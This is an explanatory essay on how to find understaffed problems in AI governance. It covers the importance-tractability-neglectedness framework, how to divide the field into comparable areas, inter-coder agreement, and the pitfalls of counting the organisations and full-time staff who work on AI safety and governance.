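# How to find understaffed problems in AI governance

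## What counts as an understaffed problem

AI governance is the set of laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, along with the work of designing, promoting and enforcing them. A problem in AI governance is understaffed when so few people work on it, relative to its importance, that one more capable person would add more there than on most alternatives. This definition is meant to help people choose between problems. For example, a foundation with money for one more salary may have two good proposals, one to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons and one to help governments monitor AI development. A lawyer with a job offer from each project faces the same choice.

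AI governance work varies a lot. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a 2022 overview, arranges it on a spectrum from research into which goals are worth pursuing, through plans and specific policy drafts, to advocacy and finally implementation by civil servants or companies. Some people forecast how fast AI will advance, some comment on the European Union's AI Act, some work out how rival companies could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and some write internal policies at AI companies.

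Catastrophic-risk governance is the part of AI governance that deals with very large harms, such as mass-casualty misuse, loss of control of AI systems or seizure of power. In an essay for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe describes several routes to catastrophe. For instance, better sensors and AI analysis of satellite images could leave a country's nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike, and developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race have a reason to cut corners on safety. An expert on nuclear deterrence can't easily switch to regulating AI companies, so the number of people in the whole field is a poor guide to whether any one part of it is understaffed.

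The usual unit for such headcounts is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time or several people whose part-time work adds up to that. Five law professors who each spend one day a week on AI liability make one FTE.

### Four kinds of shortage

People call a problem understaffed in four quite different situations, and the remedy for one can be useless for another.

A problem is sometimes understaffed because few people work on it. Neglectedness here means how little effort a problem receives now, measured in people or money. Others use the word for effort that falls short of what a problem deserves, but measuring that requires first deciding how much it deserves. If a low headcount is the only trouble, the remedy is to recruit people from neighbouring areas or start a new team.

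A problem may be understaffed because little money goes to it. A grant is the obvious remedy, but sometimes the money exists and grantmakers lack the time to distribute it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they often pass over promising projects for lack of time, so another grantmaker may help more than another donor.

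A problem can also be understaffed because jobs exist but few suitable people apply. The Scottish Government's *Employer Skills Survey 2024* calls such a job a skill-shortage vacancy, meaning one that is hard to fill because applicants lack the required skills, qualifications or experience. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a similar problem in governance. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Reading does not fix that, and the suggested remedy was to place people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Only a minority of the interviews concerned governance, so the finding is suggestive at best. Jobs and Skills Australia's *2024 OSL Key Findings and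 Insights Report* defines a shortage by what employers cannot fill at current pay and conditions, so better offers would presumably end some shortages of that kind.

Sometimes the reverse happens, and there are applicants but no jobs. The remedy is to create jobs, which requires both money and managers. MATS Research found that each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality drops, so some organisations with funding still cannot hire.

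These last two shortages can occur together. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a set of interviews with career-changers and employers, reports 670 applications for a single post at one organisation, in a field where positions stay open for months. Both can happen because applicants are not interchangeable. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that hiring managers, including some in policy, struggled to find people who could lead work independently. A field can have many beginners looking for work while it lacks team leaders, and another introductory course would add more beginners.

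The reasons vacancies are hard to fill can also change quickly. In the Scottish Government survey, the share of employers who blamed their hard-to-fill vacancies on the number of candidates fell from 49% in 2022 to 35% in 2024, while the share who blamed the quality of candidates rose from 37% to 45%. A funder who relies on a two-year-old employer survey could choose the wrong remedy.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

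Knowing which shortage a problem has does not settle whether to work on it. For that, many funders and career advisers use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at what became the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice, sets out the definitions:

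- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra person. The last term is pure arithmetic. If N people already work on a problem, one more is an increase of 1/N, so

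value of one more person ≈ importance × tractability ÷ N.

This is true by algebra. The empirical assumption is that tractability stays about the same whether N, the number of people working on the problem, is 5 or 500, so each doubling of effort solves a similar share of the problem. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns. If progress equals k times the logarithm of N, for some constant k, then one more person adds k/N, the slope of that curve.

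Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns covers research fields and, explicitly, lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Suppose an area has many separate problems, some of which take a week and some a decade. Suppose also that hard problems bring no more benefit than easy ones on average, and that each tenfold band of difficulty contains about the same number of problems. People solve the easiest band first. The next band brings the same total benefit but takes ten times as much effort, so every tenfold increase in effort produces the same amount of progress.

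The 1/N rule holds only roughly, even in his own spreadsheet models. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and effort spread evenly over all of them, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of an extra unit by a factor of only about 1.4, instead of the expected 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. So the rule can exaggerate the advantage of the emptier area, especially where few problems are left to solve.

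To illustrate the foundation's choice with invented numbers, suppose 5 FTEs work on keeping AI out of nuclear command and 50 work on government monitoring of AI development. Suppose also that the two problems are equally important and that doubling the staff on either would solve 10% of it. A sixth person on nuclear command would then solve about 2.6% of that problem, while a fifty-first person on monitoring would solve about 0.29% of theirs. The ratio is about 9, close to the 10 that the 1/N rule gives.

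This conclusion is easy to overturn. If monitoring is ten times as important, the two problems come out about even. If another 15 people work on nuclear command inside defence ministries, where outsiders can't see them, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 2.5. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. By that standard, a tenfold difference in staff alone is too small to rank one problem above the other with reasonable confidence.

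Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that it varies less than one might expect. Suppose returns are logarithmic and doubling the resources for one problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times its present resources to make the same progress. Few problems worth considering are that hard to make progress on, so tractability should vary less than importance or headcount. Governance may be a harder case, though, because it is unclear whether extra work helps or harms, as well as by how much. A commenter on that essay cites Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, as saying that almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If extra work on a problem does harm, the same formula implies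 that each new person does more harm when N is small.

### Where the 1/N rule fails

Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and much of AI governance is near its beginning. One reason it can fail is that a team can be too small to work well.

In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) looked for that minimum in the UK's 2008 assessment of university research. In their model, a group's strength comes from its members and from the pairs of members who talk to each other. Five people make 10 pairs, and ten people make 45. Quality per head therefore rises with size until the group gets too big for everyone to talk to each other, then levels off. They put the critical mass at half that breakpoint. A new recruit adds more to a large group than to one below the critical mass, the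 opposite of what the 1/N rule predicts.

The estimated critical mass was 12.5 people in politics and international studies, 15.4 in law and 5.3 in economics. I wouldn't apply these figures too literally to AI governance.

The politics data failed tests for normality, so the margin of error for politics is approximate, and university departments differ from policy teams. *Academic research groups* (2015), a follow-up to the same work, also notes that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence of a threshold below which research is poor.

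A small area is also different from a small team. Five specialists in one isolated office may be too few, while five spread across large institutes have plenty of colleagues to talk to. For this reason, 80,000 Hours expects increasing returns, where each new person adds more than the last, mostly inside organisations. But *How to choose which world problem to focus on* allows that they can also occur when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. That exception applies to much of AI governance, since the roughly 500 non-technical FTEs in a 2025 estimate would average 50 per area if divided among ten areas.

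The rule also fails when work has no value until a larger group takes it up. A bill needs a majority, so the first few votes an advocate wins change nothing if the rest never follow. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of COVID vaccines, where increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have bought almost no chance of vaccinating the world, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have bought a good chance. Another commenter, who studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors, could not find a single organisation to fund. In AI governance, even excellent rules for monitoring AI companies need advocates to take them to legislators and officials to enforce them. If nobody does either job, a second person drafting rules adds little, even if very few people draft them.

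Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework for such cases. According to the EA Forum's summary, they replace neglectedness with "leverage", the positive or negative effect that existing work has on the value of additional work.

Another objection holds even if returns diminish exactly as the rule requires. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* describes a case in which all other funders share one's values, know the facts and move their money to wherever it does most good. They would keep moving it until every funded problem offered the same return. A low headcount would then be no sign of an opportunity, and the problems with no staff at all would be the worst ones, because informed funders had already considered and rejected them.

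Real funders are less informed and less unanimous than that, so the point holds only in a weaker form. A low number is better evidence of understaffing when something unrelated to the problem's value explains it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that certain governance posts require citizenship, a security clearance, a law degree or a move to Washington or Brussels. Any of these requirements could keep an area short of people, however valuable the work. If no such reason turns up, it makes sense to ask people who considered the problem why they didn't pursue it.

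### Low compared with what

A low headcount doesn't show that a problem is understaffed unless there is a standard to compare it with. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* includes a 2022 guess that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Sixty people would be a large staff for a single clause of a bill, and the number alone doesn't show whether one more person would have been more useful in that field than elsewhere.

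Importance is the standard closest to the definition of understaffed, but it is also the most open to dispute, because someone has to judge how much harm a solution would prevent. The judgement and the headcount must also cover the same problem. Almost any area would look badly understaffed if its headcount were compared with the importance of a broader field, such as comparing the handful of people who draft federal AI bills with the importance of US AI policy as a whole.

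Comparing a problem with other areas of AI governance is easier, since the same person can count the people in each area the same way. But this only ranks the areas, and even the best-staffed one may still have too few people. Comparing AI governance with a field such as climate policy can show that AI governance as a whole is small, if the two fields are comparable. Climate policy has had decades to build up ministries and treaty bodies, so a staffing gap is partly due to AI governance being newer.

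Some writers compare safety work with the activity it is meant to check. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared AI companies' investment in safety roles with their spending on making their systems more powerful. This comparison does not show how many safety staff would be enough.

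Labour statisticians decide in advance what counts as a shortage. Jobs and Skills Australia, for example, treats an occupation as more likely to be in shortage when employers fill fewer than 67% of its vacancies. Nobody could currently apply such a test to AI governance using public sources. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no public information about hiring needs at governance organisations.

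So anyone looking for understaffed problems has to work with stand-ins. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), for example, analysed 684 federal documents, proposed as well as enacted, and describes its main measure as one of documentary attention. A topic could appear in dozens of those documents while nobody works on enforcing any of them. Each of the common methods has a stand-in of its own:

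- Counts of organisations and staff observe people.
- Publication counts observe papers.
- Research agendas and open-problem lists contain the questions that someone chose to write down.
- Expert surveys collect opinions.
- Interviews with employers and practitioners bring out vacancies, and the reasons they stay open.
- Funders' calls for proposals and grant records show money, on offer or already spent.

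## Dividing AI governance into comparable areas

Counting the people who work on each problem requires first deciding where one problem ends and the next begins. If 100 people work on US AI policy and only two of them draft federal bills, the count will reveal a possible shortage of drafters only if drafting has its own category.

Very fine categories, by contrast, can be empty by chance. For example, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* sorts documents by 24 risks and 14 sectors, which makes 336 combinations. If 500 people were distributed at random across 336 categories, about 76 would be empty.

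Splitting an area shouldn't by itself make its parts look more urgent. If an area with 50 people is divided into ten equal parts, each part has 5 people but only a tenth of the importance, so under the 1/N rule the value of one more person stays the same. As a rule of thumb, an area is about the right size when the people in it could mostly take over each other's work, and when someone could estimate how much harm solving its problem alone would prevent.

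### Five ways to divide the field

A person choosing between a research job and an advocacy job needs a division by kind of work, because the skills differ. Policy work involves less solitary thinking than research and more meetings to learn who has authority over a decision and what they want. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* divides the work along a spectrum from research to implementation. It calls research into goals "strategy research" and research into plans "tactics research", and puts field-building, which recruits and trains people for all the other kinds of work, in its own category. But organisations rarely fit in one category. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly does tactics research, policy development and advocacy, though its work on the semiconductor supply chain counts as strategy research. Anyone using this division has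 to split CSET's staff among several categories.

Someone who funds only research can divide the field by purpose, as Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* does. Problem-clarifying work covers what advanced AI will be like, who will build it and what obstacles governance faces. Option-identifying work covers which actors could shape AI, what levers they have and how others could influence them. Prescriptive work covers arguments for priorities and specific proposals, such as a licensing regime or a new international institution. Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals, which is a useful hint for a research funder. This finding doesn't show whether enough people are enforcing rules, because enforcement isn't research. Maas estimates that the review captures at best about 70% of the work on many of these questions, partly because much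 of it is unpublished.

Donors who care about a particular catastrophe will want to divide the field by threat, but governance work often addresses several threats at once. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* counts how many of its 684 documents mention each of 24 risks, and the counts add up to 2,628, or nearly four risks per document. People would be counted more than once too, since an expert on monitoring AI companies could appear under both misuse and loss of control. Whoever does the counting has to divide that expert's time between the two or accept that the totals will exceed the real headcount.

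Dividing AI governance by country or institution suits jobseekers, because citizenship, language and security clearances limit where people can work. It also suits funders who can legally pay for advocacy only in some places. The 2022 overview lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, the UK, the EU and China as hubs, and describes the Bay Area as more focused on misalignment than the others. Maas lists types of institution, including AI companies, chip suppliers, governments, standards bodies and international organisations. Comparisons between countries need equally good data on each. Most of the more than 1,000 documents classified in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* come from the United States, so a low count for Japan or Brazil would be weak evidence of a gap.

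Finally, one can divide the field by function, such as drafting rules, winning votes for them, testing AI systems, or enforcing the rules. This divides applied work more finely than the 2022 overview does. It suits a funder who already has a policy in mind and wants to know where a shortage of people would stall it.

### Crossing two divisions

Dividing the field in only one way can hide gaps that appear when two divisions are combined. One online proposal is to map AI safety organisations to the failures they try to prevent, such as misuse or the gradual loss of human influence, using an existing catalogue of risks and existing lists of organisations. This would show which failures many organisations work to prevent and which few do.

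Ticks in such a table would be misleading, though. An organisation of 30 people that spends a few hours a year on some threat would get the same tick as one that works on nothing else. FTEs are better, if anyone can estimate them. Here is an example with invented numbers, crossing function with threat:

| FTEs | Mass-casualty misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20 | 30 | 6 |
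| Drafting | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Advocacy | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Loss of control has the most staff of any threat, with 44 FTEs, but none of them work on enforcement. That may be because no rules against loss of control exist yet. If so, the remedy is to hire drafters and advocates, since an enforcement officer would have nothing to enforce. Enforcement against seizure of power also has no staff, but that may be because courts and election officials do the work without calling it AI governance. Drafting rules against seizure of power, which has no staff either, is the most promising candidate gap, meaning an area that looks understaffed but that nobody has checked yet.

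Real tables have the same problems. None of the 684 federal documents mentions AI welfare, so all 14 cells in that row are empty. Only nine mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and only 48 mention real estate. If the two topics were unrelated, an average of 0.6 documents would mention both, and their shared cell would be empty about half the time by chance.

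A whole sector can also have little coverage without being neglected. The archive behind the study mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and such laws heavily regulate finance and health care. It may also lack classified documents on national security. Hotels and restaurants have adopted less AI than many other businesses, which may explain why only 33 documents mention their sector.

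The scoring rule also affects how well covered a risk appears. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* compares 21 prominent laws, frameworks and company policies with 29 types of risk, scoring each from 0 to 3 on what it requires. Aspirational language in a preamble earns 1 at most, because the author preferred to undercount coverage. In the federal study, even a brief mention counts towards a risk's coverage. A declaration that expresses aspirations about many risks but requires nothing could therefore appear to have wide coverage under the federal study's rule and almost none under the other.

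Social scientists have long made tables of this kind, called evidence and gap maps, usually with interventions as rows, outcomes as columns and studies in the cells. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* says that making one realistically takes 6–12 months, and that the maps usually show what evidence exists but not the findings. Even in this established practice, researchers often infer gaps from empty cells informally. A review of about 150 maps, *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, found that 84% mentioned gaps in the discussion but only 33% considered them in the methods section.

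### Two professions with one name

The term "AI governance" covers very different groups of people. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is mostly about people who help companies use AI lawfully and responsibly. Boston Consulting Group, one of its case studies, built a tool that catalogues the firm's internal and client projects and tracks the risks of each. In a survey from spring 2024, Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) found that primary responsibility for AI governance most often lay with privacy teams (22%), legal and compliance teams (22%) or IT (17%).

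This population is much larger than the one working on catastrophic risks. The organisations surveyed expected to need an average of 9.8 people each for AI governance over the next year. If that average held for all 671 respondents, and each worked for a different organisation, those organisations would need about 6,600 people, 13 times the estimate of roughly 500 non-technical FTEs in AI safety worldwide.

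The shortages differ as well. Only 10 of the 671 respondents said their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months. That is evidence about corporate compliance, though a funder could easily quote it as proof of a severe shortage in AI governance. It doesn't help much in judging whether anyone is working on, say, how governments could detect a secret attempt to build dangerous AI. The two groups overlap at AI developers. Cohere, which builds large language models, is another of the IAPP's case studies, and some of its staff might belong in both counts.

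Even within catastrophic-risk governance, one can count people by their motive or by the subject of their work. The 2022 guess of about 60 people covered those motivated by AI's very long-term effects. A commenter on that overview pointed out that very few people at CSET had this motive, although people who do have it consider much of CSET's output relevant. Maas rejects motive as a test and includes any research that helps with the problem, even historical studies of other technologies. Subject is usually the better test for finding understaffed problems, because an author's motive doesn't change how useful a paper on export controls is.

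### When two readers disagree

People who agree on a category can still disagree about which items belong in it. On LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, one user made a spreadsheet of posts tagged "AI" and judged 34% clearly relevant to governance and another 12% doubtful. Another user read the titles in the same spreadsheet and counted four relevant posts and one doubtful one, or 12–15%.

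Their figures differed mainly because they had counted different posts, which they discovered only after disagreeing. The spreadsheet's maker had counted every post at all relevant to AI policy, even if policy wasn't its main subject. That included a post by a writer who nearly always discusses policy somewhere. The critic had counted only posts whose titles were about policy. They could also have used a different denominator, such as all posts on the site, including those not about AI. The spreadsheet's maker guessed that governance made up 10–20% of that total.

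Cohen's kappa measures how far two such readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of yes answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose one reader counted 34% of the posts as governance and the critic counted 12%, all of which the first reader had also counted. They then agree on 78% of the posts, the 12% that both counted and the 66% that neither did. By chance, both would count about 4% (0.34 × 0.12) and neither would count about 58% (0.66 × 0.88), so they would agree on 62%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.42. Counting each reader's doubtful posts as governance lowers it to about 0.34. If four posts make up 12%, there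 are only about 33 posts in total, so the margin of error on the 0.42 is nearly 0.4 either way.

Raw agreement is most misleading for rare categories, which are the ones that look like gaps. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two of the authors used a shared guide to label sentences from US companies' annual reports. They agreed on 95.5% of labels for reputational risk and 90% for legal risk, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for reputational risk (0.75 against 0.80). These figures imply chance agreement of about 82% for reputational risk and 50% for legal risk, as we would expect if the coders applied the reputational label to about one sentence in ten and the legal label to about half.

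In an extreme case, two coders could each assign 2% of documents to a small area without choosing any of the same documents. They would agree on the other 96%, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

Language models reduce the work of classifying documents, but their classifications can still be wrong. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a comparison of five models with six human reviewers on six documents, after which the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. Six documents are too few to show how a model handles a topic that appears in 1% of documents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* carried a warning that the model had misinterpreted "governance failure", so its high count for that risk was unusable. The Initiative also found that the model tends to mark a topic as covered when a document merely contains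 governance language, which hides gaps.

### Writing the rules down

The first part of the remedy is for coders to write inclusion rules before they sort anything. In the federal study, a document that describes governance structures counts under "governance failure" only if it also describes how those structures might fail. Rules for the LessWrong posts would have to specify whether a post counts if one paragraph in ten is about policy, and whether to judge by the title or the whole text. Rules for people would have to specify how to count a lawyer who spends a day a week on AI.

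Two coders should then sort the same sample separately, calculate kappa for each area and discuss their disagreements. If they revise the rules, they need to test the new ones on a fresh sample, because they have already discussed the old one.

Last, they should publish the definitions and the borderline cases, with the decision on each, so that other people can catch mistakes. For instance, the appendix to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* swaps the definitions of weapons development and fraud, printing each under the other's heading. This is probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about which of the two risks 160 documents mention and which one 112 mention.

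Publishing the borderline cases also lets readers recount under a stricter or looser rule. The two LessWrong estimates differ by a factor of nearly three. If a headcount were equally uncertain, the 1/N rule would make the value of one more person uncertain by the same factor.

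## Counting organisations and people

The most direct way to see how many people work on a problem is to list the organisations that work on it and count their staff. Stephen McAleese did this for the whole of AI safety in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and estimated that there were roughly 500 non-technical FTEs, a category that covers governance, policy research, advocacy and forecasting.

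In spring 2026, a contractor for MATS Research spent several weeks on a more ambitious count, trying to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. MATS owns the data and planned to publish a formal report later that year. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), contain no totals but describe many of the problems that come up in such a count.

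Counting organisations and people takes five steps: listing the organisations, finding out how many people each employs, dividing those people's time between areas, removing duplicates and defunct organisations, and dating the result.

### Listing the organisations

A directory is the quickest place to start. The map at AISafety.com, relaunched in *Map of AI Safety v2*, divides the field into 16 categories, including governance and advocacy. Its makers accept corrections from users and move discontinued projects to a "graveyard".

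The map has more entries than organisations, though. It includes blogs, podcasts and courses, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has separate entries for itself, its grant fund and its fellowship.

A community's directory also mostly lists organisations the community has heard of. It may omit a consumer group that lobbies on AI bills, or the legislator's aide who drafts them. It helps to look for such people in records of the work itself. For US legislation, these include lobbying disclosures, hearing witness lists and the names on responses to public consultations.

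To find organisations, McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then estimated staff numbers himself by visiting their websites. This division of work is sensible because a human can quickly check whether an organisation exists, but a wrong headcount from an AI tool is much harder to spot.

### Finding staff numbers

For an earlier count, in 2022, McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable. Web pages listing an organisation's researchers came first, then people who work there, then publications and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn.

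Staff pages often include advisers and affiliates who work elsewhere, and leave out contractors. The MATS contractor said that no count of the field would include the contractor's own work. LinkedIn relies on people updating their profiles, so it can include some who have left. Publications miss the advocates and managers who rarely publish. No public source lists everyone in government, and people doing classified work are especially likely to be missing.

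US charities also file a public tax return, Form 990, which gives their spending and number of employees. These returns come out long after the year they describe, and they count everyone employed during that year, including people who left partway through. They also cover the whole legal entity, including any work outside AI governance. A small project that is legally part of another charity usually files no return of its own.

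Some organisations publish almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company, raised $3 billion in two years and has an estimated 50 employees, but its whole public output seemed to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for applicants, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. The company does technical work, but a governance group could be equally quiet. It is better to email such organisations than to guess from their websites.

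### Dividing people's time

Many organisations work only partly on AI governance, so their staff numbers need scaling down. The number of FTEs in an area is the sum, over everyone in it, of

share of a full-time job × share of working time spent on the area.

Someone who works three days a week and spends half of that time on export controls adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 FTE to export controls. Each person's FTE across all areas should add up to no more than 1. Support staff's time can be divided in the same proportions as the research, so if a quarter of an institute's research is on AI governance, a quarter of its accountant's time counts too.

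The share of an organisation's work that counts as AI safety is usually a guess. Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers researching global problems, puts an estimated 10–25% of its money and effort into people working on AI risk. The MATS contractor found it odd to count a fifth of a general fellowship as part of the AI safety field, and expected such cases to become far more common. The share is even harder to estimate for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which manages research expenses for 26 groups, many of which don't work on AI, and also helps a large foundation administer grants.

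A range shows the uncertainty in counts like these better than a single number does. In 2022 McAleese gave a low, middle and high estimate for each organisation. His first estimate for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was 10, with a range from 5 to 70. After readers objected, he cut it to 4, with a range from 3 to 10. The 2025 tables give only single figures, so readers can't tell which ones are reliable.

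### Removing duplicates and defunct organisations

A contractor mapping the field for MATS found the same man in senior positions at four organisations. He had funded many safety groups, and the funding often led to a leadership or advisory role. A count based on staff pages would include him four times, though his work for all four may add up to less than one full-time job.

Nobody knows how common this is. Bernholz and Blake, in *AI Civil Society Database*, describe a Stanford project built partly to test whether a small, closely connected group of people is behind hundreds of new organisations concerned with "trustworthy" or "safe" AI, but they don't report an answer. The practical remedy is to record names as well as numbers, at least for senior staff, and sort the spreadsheet by name.

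Whole organisations can be duplicates too. McAleese's technical list had Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, until a reader noticed. His non-technical list gives 10 FTEs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international discussions of AI. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the association is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own. The people who do its work presumably have jobs at its member institutions, so counting staff for both the association and its members would count those people twice.

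Defunct organisations are easy to mistake for active ones because their websites stay online. The contractor found many sites that someone had apparently built in a weekend and then abandoned, with a statement of the problem, a call to action and a contact address. But one group that looked abandoned may have been working quietly, and another with a similar website had nine staff and a six-figure advertising campaign. Recent publications, recent job adverts or a reply to an email are better evidence that an organisation is active than the look of its website.

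### Dating the result

Counts go out of date quickly. In early 2025, an opinion article in European Business Review put the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, at around 85 people, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. By mid-2025 the office had more than 100 experts, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and an undated European Commission page gives a figure of more than 125 staff.

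In 2026 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). That July, Fortune (2026) reported that another 38 people would join to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were in addition to the 40 or so in the safety unit, the number of people doing this work nearly doubled.

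A funder who read the early 2025 article in late 2026 might fund work on a gap that the Commission had already started to fill. Each row of the spreadsheet should therefore have its own date, since one row may come from last week's staff page and another from a tax return from two years ago.

### What McAleese found

McAleese's original tables from September 2025 list 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs and 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs. Of the technical organisations, 68 were still active, with 620 FTEs. After corrections, the non-technical list grew to 49 organisations with 500 FTEs, and the technical total fell to 629 FTEs. He rounds these totals to 500 non-technical and 600 technical FTEs.

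The original non-technical table gives each organisation one category. Adding up the rows gives these totals:

| Category | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 |
| Research | 17 | 161 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 |
| Whistleblower support | 1 | 5 |
| Watchdog | 1 | 1 |

The advocacy total depends heavily on a few decisions about which organisations to count, so it is weak evidence that advocacy is understaffed compared with research. McAleese counts The Future Society (18 FTEs) and the AI Futures Project (5 FTEs) as advocacy, whereas the AISafety.com map puts the first under governance and the second under forecasting. Moving both would cut advocacy from 79 FTEs to 56. His original list also leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 employees, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. Adding all of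 them to the original 79 would raise the total to 113. Under the 1/N rule, one more advocate would be about twice as valuable if the total were 56 than if it were 113.

The categories are also too broad for many decisions. "Governance" includes both the EU AI Office, which enforces rules, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which mostly does research. The table doesn't divide people by country either, so it can't replace a count like Jason Green-Lowe's, which compares researchers with advocates in the US.

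### What readers said was wrong

A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley raised the most basic objection, which was that the total counted only people working at AI safety organisations, while many others work on safety at places that don't describe themselves that way. McAleese agreed that his tables would leave out a researcher who splits their time between safety and ordinary work on language models, and he considered adding an "other" category for such people.

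The same critic noticed that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical list, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. He suggested some American "responsible AI" initiatives might belong on it too. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as he could and would add any that readers suggested. Others questioned the choice of companies. The non-technical table lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic. McAleese said he would include more of the leading AI companies.

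Some figures for individual organisations were too low and others too high. McAleese had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTEs, but one of its members estimated 18. He had put the Leverhulme Centre at 25, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI, which would mean about 6 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, may have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

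Errors like these partly cancel in the overall total but not within each area, and a search for understaffed problems depends on the area figures. Correcting the Leverhulme Centre's entry alone would remove about 19 FTEs, or 12%, from the research category.

Public bodies are useful for testing headcount estimates because official figures exist for some of them. McAleese gives the EU AI Office 50 FTEs, about half the official total from mid-2025. But that total includes units for robotics, health and "AI for societal good". The safety unit had just over 40 people even in 2026, so 50 is a reasonable estimate of the staff whose work is relevant to catastrophic risk. It is too low as an estimate of how many people implement the AI Act as a whole.

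McAleese's two tables list 25 non-technical and 50 technical FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute. Months earlier, the opinion article in European Business Review had put its staff at over 150, more than twice his total. According to the article, all of the institute's work concerns advanced AI, so a narrower definition of safety explains less of this difference. But the article was arguing that the EU had fallen behind, and it is weaker evidence than an official figure.

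### Has the field grown fivefold?

McAleese counted about 100 non-technical and 300 technical FTEs in 2022, so the non-technical field seems to have grown fivefold in three years. As further evidence of growth, he notes that the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 to over 300. But researchers choose their own tags, so some of that increase may come from people who already did this work and started calling it AI governance.

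Part of the fivefold growth is real. Of the 489 FTEs, 195 are at organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later, such as the UK institute and the EU AI Office. The other 294 are at older organisations, and are nearly three times his total for the whole non-technical field in 2022. Some of these organisations grew, but he also seems to have counted more generously the second time. The Leverhulme Centre went from 4 FTEs to 25 between the two counts, and if only a quarter of its work is relevant, nearly all of that increase came from the change in counting.

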